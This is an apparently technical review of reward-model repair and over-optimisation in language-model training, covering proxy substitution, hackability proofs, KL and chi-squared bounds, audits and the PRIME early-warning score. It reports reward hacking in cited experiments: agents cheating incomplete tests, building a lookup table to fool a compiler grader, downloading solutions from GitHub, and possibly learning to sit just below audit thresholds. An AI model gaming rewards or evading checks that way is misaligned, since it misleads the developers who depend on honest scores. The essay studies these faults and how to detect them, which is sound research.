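Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, repair a reward model by changing how much each preference pair counts in its training. They first estimate each pair's susceptibility, which measures how a benchmark loss would respond if that pair had more weight. To do this, they sample many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model and record whether the two losses rise and fall together:

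$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the benchmark loss, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative value means that increasing the pair's weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers choose the changes they want in several benchmark losses, calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should produce them, and retrain. If a pair's weight comes out negative, they swap its preferred and rejected answers.

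The target came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. In its Hard group, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its Easy group the correct one is. Wang and colleagues asked for a lower loss on Hard and a higher loss on Easy, first for the benchmark as a whole and then separately for five kinds of prompt. The results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over five runs, were:

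| Accuracy | Original weights | Target for the whole benchmark | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| Safety prompts that deserve an answer, Easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The simpler target reduced the reward model's preference for elaborate style but did not improve its overall accuracy. Accuracy also fell sharply on safety prompts that deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Because the preferred answers were long, the method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop on the affected prompts from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on Hard.

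The weights transferred well to smaller and larger Gemma models, but only weakly to a Llama model. Estimating them took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues compare their method with SteerRM, which needs no retraining and suppresses features inside the reward model that respond to formatting. SteerRM's best Hard gain in its main configuration was 10.3 points. These are all benchmark results. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with the reweighted models, and they used RM-Bench both to define their target and to measure their success.

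### When a repair moves the bias

A policy trained on the first reweighted model might have become less wordy and more inclined to refuse. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases in which a repair weakens one proxy and training shifts towards another that correlates with it. To detect such a shift, they compare a policy $\pi$ trained on the original reward with a policy $\pi'$ trained on the repaired one:

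$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_j],\qquad \Delta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}].$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in the average of suspect $j$, for every suspect except the repaired one, and $\Delta J$ is the change in true quality. Together they define the possible outcomes:

| True quality | Other suspects stay the same | Another suspect changes |
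|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definitions count both rises and falls in another suspected proxy, so a developer should report the direction of each change. Lamparth and colleagues add a category for repairs whose outcome depends on the audit distribution used to design them. In one of their simulations, changing only the audit sample's average on the targeted feature moved the estimated correction from 1.0 to −1.4 and changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

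They also produced harmful substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest penalty, as intended. Between the same two settings, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also predicted correctness less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who tested only on MMLU would have missed the damage.

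Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change, though how it did so is less certain. Confident wording may have recovered reward that the policy could no longer get through length, or the policy's shorter responses may just have left out doubts and explanations. Measures of sycophancy did not change significantly. The experiment covers only one small policy and one reward model, but it shows that a common fix can do harm even when it achieves its stated aim.

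### Why the audit distribution may not reveal the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical results on the audit distribution. This holds for any score calculated from that sample, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose that length, confidence and quality each have a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers. The reward is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length. Under the exact solution for the KL-penalised objective, training raises each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Removing length therefore changes the averages by

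$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta J=-\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. With $\beta=1$, four starting policies could give these outcomes:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
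| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

If the audit distribution is a fixed benchmark, its responses, scores and quality labels are the same in all four rows, so any calculation on them gives the same answer for every row. The outcome depends on correlations in text that the benchmark does not contain.

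The proof shows only that such cases exist, not that every repair is ambiguous. It also keeps the audit distribution fixed while varying the starting policy. That is realistic for public benchmarks, but a scan that samples from the starting policy would find different correlations in the four rows. With true quality labels, the developer could in principle predict the outcome by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the exact solution does. In practice, a few responses would dominate the estimate. With $\beta=0.05$, a response scoring half a point higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight.

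Some of the other assumptions hold only roughly. Real training stops short of the exact solution. The framework requires each feature to be able to vary while the others stay fixed, but a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks. It also requires designers to class each feature as either spurious or relevant, but length is often partly both. Lamparth and colleagues would usually class such a feature as relevant and not count a shift towards it, so their method can miss some substitution. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out.

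The most important condition, that the suspected proxies are correlated, holds in practice. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A change in the reward for length could therefore also affect sycophancy.

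Published repairs rarely include the evidence needed to rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 repairs and found that five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved a measure of quality in the resulting policy, but their developers did not report changes across the other suspected proxies. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured the policy's true quality.

### The retest

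A retest has to measure every suspect and true quality, and it has to do so on responses that the repaired reward favours. The developer can start with a cheap version and train only if the repair passes:

1. Repeat the regression and paired edits for all suspects on new responses from the starting policy.
2. Sample 64 answers to each of several hundred new prompts. From each set of 64, select one answer with the original reward and one with the repaired reward.
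3. Measure every suspect in both groups of selected answers. Have experts grade the answers without knowing which reward selected them.
4. Train two policies briefly with the same settings, one on each reward, and repeat the third step on their answers.

Selecting the best of 64 answers (best-of-$n$ sampling) brings out features that are uncommon in an ordinary sample. But it can only select answers that the starting policy already writes, so the short training runs are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting policies from different model families. They cite evidence from RewardBench 2 that a reward model with high benchmark scores can work poorly with a policy from another family.

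A repair may also change the spread of the scores. In the exact solution, multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. A repaired reward with a smaller spread could therefore seem safer only because the policy moved less. The developer should record the standard deviation of scores within prompts before and after the repair, and rescale the repaired scores before the short runs.

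The number of prompts depends on the smallest change that matters. Suppose the difference in stated confidence between the two selected answers has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.04, the size of the rise in the length experiment, the developer needs about

$$\left(\frac{2.8\times 0.2}{0.04}\right)^2=196$$

prompts. Testing many suspects also produces false alarms. With ten independent suspects and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The developer should therefore repeat the measurement on new prompts before rejecting a repair because of one unexpected change.

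If quality falls and no other suspect feature changes, the developer can apply the repair at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. An improvement at one of these settings suggests that the original repair was too strong. If every setting lowers quality, the feature probably carried real information, and the developer should reconsider whether it belongs on the suspect list. If another suspect feature has risen, the next repair has to address both features at once and pass the same retest.

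### A record for the reviewer

The record should let someone outside the team check the decision without relying on the team's account of it. It can fit on one page, as in this invented example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward and policy | Reward model version 3, starting policy version 12 |
| Lists and limits | Version 2, which the team dated before scoring any responses |
| Finding | Padding adds 0.3 points per 100 words, and a major factual error costs 1.1 points, in 400 edited pairs |
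| Decision | Subtract 0.3 points per 100 words |
| Reason | The effect is similar for all prompt types, and experts do not prefer the padded answers |
| Retest | Best of 64 answers to each of 400 new prompts, with blind grading by experts |
| Spread of scores within prompts | 1.4 before the repair, 1.2 after |
| Not measured | Humour, use of examples |
| Verdict | Repair rejected because of harmful substitution |
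| Next step | Test a joint correction for length and confidence, with a named person responsible |

The results of the retest go underneath. A measure passes only if its whole 95% confidence interval meets the limit:

| Measure | Original reward | Repaired reward | Change, with 95% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 410 | 290 | −120 (−135 to −105) | Fall of at least 50 | Pass |
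| Stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | Rise of at most 0.02 | Fail |
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 31% | 30% | −1 point (−4 to +2) | Rise of at most 3 points | Pass |
| Correct answers | 71% | 66% | −5 points (−8 to −2) | Fall of at most 1 point | Fail |

The team should attach the prompts, all the scored responses, the experts' grades and the code for the correction. A reviewer can then recompute each figure, check that the team set the limits before scoring the responses, and independently grade a random sample of the selected answers.

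## Why a reward that passes can still be over-optimised

Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to an exploit that appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses from the starting policy. A scan of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. A training run of 300 steps with 256 responses each produces 76,800 responses, so the policy would use the exploit about eight times even if training didn't encourage it. To rule out an exploit this rare with 95% confidence, the developer would need to scan about 30,000 responses without finding one.

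Eight encounters may be too few for the policy to learn the exploit. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, policies exploited only patterns that began with about two or more rewarded responses per step, and this pattern would appear once every 39 steps. But with about 25,000 responses per step, as in Xiaomi's training, it would appear two or three times in each step.

A KL penalty may not prevent the exploit either. If the starting policy uses the exploit in 0.01% of responses, a policy that always uses it can be as little as $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats away. If the exploit also scores 0.5 points more than every other response and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised reward uses the exploit in 69% of responses.

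### No imperfect reward is safe for every policy

A developer might hope for a reward that is imperfect but can never mislead training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such rewards hardly exist. They call a training reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)<J_{\text{train}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

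where $J$ is a policy's average reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the training reward and lower true quality.

Even a reward that ranks every response correctly can be hackable. Consider three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on both reward and quality. A policy that always writes B has a higher reward, 6, but a quality of only 2. The answers have the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ, so reward and quality can give different rankings of policies when a policy mixes answers.

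Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a reward avoids this problem only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, or if either the reward or true quality is the same for every policy. The same holds for the set of policies with nearly the highest reward, and for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

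There are exceptions when the policy must come from a finite set. Suppose a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never scores a plan above one that cleans more rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Language-model policies assign a probability to every response, so these exceptions don't apply to them.

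The definition is very strict because it counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. A developer therefore can't expect a scan to certify a reward for every possible policy. It is more useful to ask how far a policy can move before the scan's evidence stops applying.

### A small average error can allow a large loss

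Suppose the reward in the opening example equals true quality for every response except the exploit. Ordinary responses have an average quality of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 3. The exploit has a quality of −5 but a reward of 5. Because the exploit is rare, the average error of the reward is only 0.001 points, and the correlation between reward and quality is 0.995. But the policy with the highest reward always uses the exploit, so its quality is −5 when 3 was possible. This loss of 8 points is called regret.

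Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a limit on how bad such an outcome can be. They start from a reward $\tilde R$ that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward $R$ on the behaviour of a base policy $\pi_0$, and say that reward hacking occurs if optimising $\tilde R$ produces a policy with a lower true reward than $\pi_0$. For any policy $\pi$ that takes no action the base policy would never take,

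$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the change in true reward, and the first term in the brackets is the change in training reward, both in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right],$$

which becomes very large when the trained policy often does things the base policy rarely did. For the policy that always uses the exploit, it is 9,999. The formula then allows true quality to fall by 5.0 standard deviations, which is almost exactly how far it does fall in the example.

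A scan may give the wrong value of $\rho$. If the 2,000 sampled responses don't include the exploit, reward and quality match perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1. The formula would then predict that every gain in reward is a gain in quality.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the training reward, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If $g$ is the gain in training reward in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward becomes

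$$\rho g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The table applies both formulas to a reward with a correlation of 0.8. It assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that training follows the exact solution, which makes the KL divergence $g^2/2$ and the chi-squared divergence $e^{g^2}-1$.

| Gain in training reward | KL divergence in nats | Gain in quality if the relationship stays linear | Guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed by Liu and colleagues |
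|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −2.99 | −2.63 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | −63.8 | −51.6 |

Both guarantees become negative at about 0.9 nats. A negative value means that the correlation no longer rules out a fall in quality, though a fall isn't certain. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five simulated environments, but their method requires the developer to choose a value for $\rho$.

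Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties in training. For a language model, they used a small reward model for training and a larger one as the gold reward. The gold reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Both penalty results use the best strength for that type of penalty, which a developer could not identify without a gold reward.

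The choice of penalty matters more for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, the training reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes a policy's individual actions but can still leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. A KL divergence penalty on changes in individual actions gave a true reward of −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on changes in the states the policy reached and the actions it took there gave −47.6.

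### Rare but extreme scores

A reward error can also be dangerous because of its size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. True quality barely improves under these policies if it is not heavy-tailed as well.

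Such a policy only has to write the highest-scoring responses slightly more often. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for a reward model with a heavy tail and $e^{-t}$ for one with a light tail. In each case, a policy raises this probability to $1/t$:

| Score $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
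| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

The average reward rises by about 1.5 points in every row with the heavy tail and by about 1 point with the light tail. With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less KL divergence as the responses become rarer and more extreme, so a penalty on KL divergence can't prevent it.

A light tail is safer, but only under another assumption. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided that quality itself has no maximum. They think that independence probably fails in practice, and they give an example of an error that averages zero at every level of quality but still causes trouble. Quality has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad responses,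 but for those within one standard deviation of the average it contains an error with a standard deviation of 2. If a developer keeps only responses above a certain reward, their average quality is as follows:

| Minimum reward | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Stricter selection improves quality at first and then reduces it, because more of the highest scores come from mediocre responses that the reward overrates by chance. The correlation between reward and quality in the full sample is 0.52, and a regression would find no bias at any level of quality. A developer can check for this pattern by comparing how much the reward's errors vary across kinds of response.

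Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. An automated search found high-scoring but very improbable strings. Using the best of them in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails were therefore not an obvious problem for this model, though no search can cover every possible string. A 1-to-10 grade or a pass/fail verdict has a fixed maximum, so heavy tails can't produce unlimited reward, but other kinds of over-optimisation are still possible.

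### How true quality changes during training

Researchers often plot the training reward and the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence. With normally distributed rewards, the exact solution raises the average reward by $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$ standard deviations, so the training reward follows a straight line on this plot. The gold reward would follow a straight but flatter line if its relationship with the training reward stayed the same, so over-optimisation appears as a bend in the gold line. Kwa and colleagues credit the term "over-optimisation" to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that true quality started to fall when the KL divergence grew too large.

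Performance on the intended task can fall steeply during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests that it could cheat in three ways. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A developer who had looked only at the first 100 steps would have seen both rates improving.

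Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a milder pattern, in which quality stopped improving but hardly fell. They borrow the term "rent" from economics for reward that true quality does not justify. If $z_p$ is the training reward and $z_g$ the gold reward, both in standard deviations, rent is $z_p-z_g$. The capture index is the share of the gain in training reward that the gold reward does not confirm:

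$$\text{capture index}=1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

A value of 0 means that the whole gain is real, and a value above 1 means that quality has fallen.

The policies and training reward models had 1 to 2 billion parameters. The main experiments trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model, in all four combinations. The researchers gave the stronger Qwen reward model less training data so that both reward models were 79.8% accurate on new preference pairs. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, and the researchers checked it using language models from another family. Each run lasted 600 steps with 512 responses per step.

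At the end of training, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. In the first Qwen run, the gold reward stopped rising at about step 370 while the training reward kept rising. The gold reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak in any run. Wang and colleagues attribute this small decline to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward declined more than in runs with stronger penalties.

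### What the reward models paid for

Wang and colleagues measured how much extra reward a reward model gives a response for a particular behaviour. To find candidate behaviours, they paired responses with nearly equal gold rewards but very different training rewards, and had a language model describe the differences. They then wrote eight rules that each remove one behaviour, such as formatting or a closing summary, and measured how much of the extra reward disappeared with it.

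Two reward models with the same accuracy differed in how much they rewarded particular features. Under the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the Qwen policy's excess reward. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% with either policy, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%.

Together, the eight rules explained only 6% to 30% of the unearned reward. Length was associated with another 14% to 30%, though part of this overlaps with formatting. At least half of the unearned reward therefore came from something other than these features. A list of suspected proxies that covered only style could have described these reward models correctly and still missed most of what the policies gained from them.

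Some of the missing rent came from how the policies handled facts they did not know. Wang and colleagues asked 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The percentages for the trained policies are averages over three runs:

| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
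|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained with the Llama reward model usually gave advice on how to look up an answer instead of giving the answer. The change was smaller under the Qwen reward model because both policies were already inventing details in most cases.

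A scan before training would have caught only one of these problems. On responses from the two starting policies, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model showed no preference either way on the starting Qwen policy's responses. After that policy had trained against it, the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations below responses that avoided answering. The reward model's weights had not changed, so this preference became visible only because the policy's responses had.

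Selecting the best of many responses would not have revealed the formatting problem either. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses per prompt from each starting policy, and formatting accounted for none of the rent in the responses the reward models selected. In the Qwen run, formatting's share of the rent was negative at step 100 and reached 35% only by step 600.

Both reward models had a known flaw. They gave about the same score whether or not a response followed a user's wrong suggestion, even though the gold reward was much lower when it did. Training did not make the policies more likely to follow such suggestions, because doing so earned no extra reward.

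### Spending a gold reward during training

Wang and colleagues then tested what happens if some responses receive the gold reward during training. In their random audits, each response has a probability $p$ of being checked. A checked response receives

$$z_g-F\max(0,\;z_p-z_g-\tau)$$

instead of the training reward. The limit $\tau$ is the rent that 90% of the starting policy's responses stay below, and $F$ is the size of the fine for exceeding it. The researchers kept $pF$ equal to 1 in the three main conditions, so that rare audits carried large fines and frequent audits small ones.

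Because these policies trained partly on the gold reward, it could no longer serve as an independent measure of quality. Two Gemma judges instead compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy:

| Condition | Share of responses checked | Fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | None | 66.6% |
| Rare audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Gold reward without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
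| Frequent audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits | 5% planned, 8.2% actual | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 0 | None | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 0 | None | 61.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the share of responses audited raised the win rate by about 4 points. Rare audits reduced the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges found the answers hardly better. One reason may be that an occasional huge penalty lets a few responses dominate an update. The experiment doesn't show that certainty of detection matters in itself, because frequent audits also give the policy more accurate rewards.

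Targeted audits checked a response when the training reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from the other family did. They produced the highest win rate, but improved it no more per check than random audits did. They also became more expensive as the policy changed. Slightly more responses than expected scored just below the threshold for a check, which could mean that the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the difference from random audits was within the margin of error.

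The two fixes without audits did worse than no fix at all. The length penalty kept answers short, and the combined reward was meant to stop a policy from exploiting either model alone, but neither addressed what the reward models were rewarding.

### Faults that appeared after training began

Task environments raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents on 147 environments. The company audited the environments before training and again every one to three days during it, with 10,000 to 100,000 attempts in each round. By the end of the run, it had made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

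Many of the fixes repaired crashes, broken tasks or wrong grades, while others concerned reward hacking. Sixty environments had leaked some form of the reference answer, often through feedback or error messages, and in 16 a constant answer earned much of the score. In a test of graphics drivers, for example, the points a driver could earn by rejecting every program made up about 80% of each of the three highest scores.

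Fuzzing before training can find some of these faults. Others appear only when an agent is capable of inventing the exploit. In one task, agents had to write a C compiler. The grader tested it on altered copies of public programs so that agents could not memorise the expected outputs, but the alterations changed only names and spacing. One agent built a table of expected outputs and looked up each program while ignoring its names and spacing. This matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best score without cheating was 289.

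After some repairs, agents also found other ways to hack the reward. In a set of software tasks called OpenSWE, agents could read the solution in the project's version history. After the company removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 attempts in one audit downloaded the project or its solution from GitHub instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues conclude that a fix should ensure the property that the task needs, such as the solution being unavailable by any route. They also conclude that examining training attempts uncovered many kinds of fault before code review did.

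The report shows that auditing before training was not enough for a capable policy and a large collection of environments. It doesn't give the number of faults the first audits removed, so we can't tell what share they missed.

### Checks during training

The most direct check is to compare gains in the training reward with gains in a gold reward. At regular intervals, the developer has the policy answer the same held-out prompts, grades the answers with both rewards, and calculates the capture index for the period since the last check. An index calculated from the start of training reacts too slowly. Suppose the training reward rises by 1.0 and the gold reward by 0.9 in the first 200 steps. In the next 200, the training reward rises by 0.5 and the gold reward stays flat. The index since the start is only 0.4, even though none of the latest gain appears in the gold reward.

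The sample has to be large enough to detect a small decline. If the change in gold reward between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the developer needs about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1. The developer should not train on this gold reward. If audits feed some of it into training, the final grading should be done by experts or by a judge from another model family.

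The second check is to repeat the scan on new responses from the current policy, which can find an exploit soon after it begins to spread. In the opening example, a sample of 2,000 has a 95% chance of including the exploit once its frequency reaches 0.15%, which is 15 times its original frequency but still rare. One example in 2,000 won't affect a regression, so someone should also read the highest-scoring responses. The repeated scan should also cover known flaws with low exposure, because some patterns take over only after another exploit has spread.

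The developer can also test whether the policy understands a known exploit before the policy uses it often. Beigi, Jin and Huang call this ability PRIME, from the title of their paper. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of wrong programs that pass the incomplete tests, and asked it whether each program solves the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what makes it pass. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the policy earned at least 4 on all three questions.

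The PRIME score reached 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the policy began to hack in at least 25% of its own solutions. The score also helped predict hacking when little was visible. Among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5%, those with high PRIME scores averaged 37% hacking after 20 more steps, while those with low scores averaged 5%.

Beigi and colleagues also replaced the flawed reward with the complete tests at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who repairs a reward mid-run should consider returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, since the current policy may quickly exploit a similar flaw.

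The score has limits as a warning. A policy may have learned how an exploit works even when using it earns no extra reward, as happened during training on the complete tests. The researchers chose the warning level of 0.35 after seeing the results, and they tested only programming tasks with three known exploits. The method also needs examples of an exploit, so it can't warn of exploits that nobody has found.

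### Whether the scan is still worth doing

One argument for scanning is that the exploits it misses are also the ones that training takes longest to find. An exploit in 1% of responses would appear about 20 times in a sample of 2,000, and a policy generating 256 responses per step would use it about two or three times per step. Removing it before training prevents the most immediate damage. The developer also learns from the scan which behaviours to count during training, and gets the examples that a PRIME test requires.

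The first part of this reply is convincing for flaws that a repair removes completely, such as a constant answer that earns most of the score. It is weaker for flaws with close substitutes, because the policy may soon learn to exploit a substitute instead. The scan then delays over-optimisation only briefly, unless the repair covers the substitutes too.

The watch list is useful but incomplete. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it could have included formatting and invented details, but nothing in the starting policy's responses suggested that training with the Llama reward model would make a policy stop answering questions. Grading with a gold reward could have revealed the harm without anyone naming the behaviour first. Grading 780 responses every 50 steps would take about 9,400 grades over their 600 steps, compared with about 61,000 for their frequent audits. A developer without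 the budget for both a longer scan and this regular grading should shorten the scan once it has covered the common exploits.
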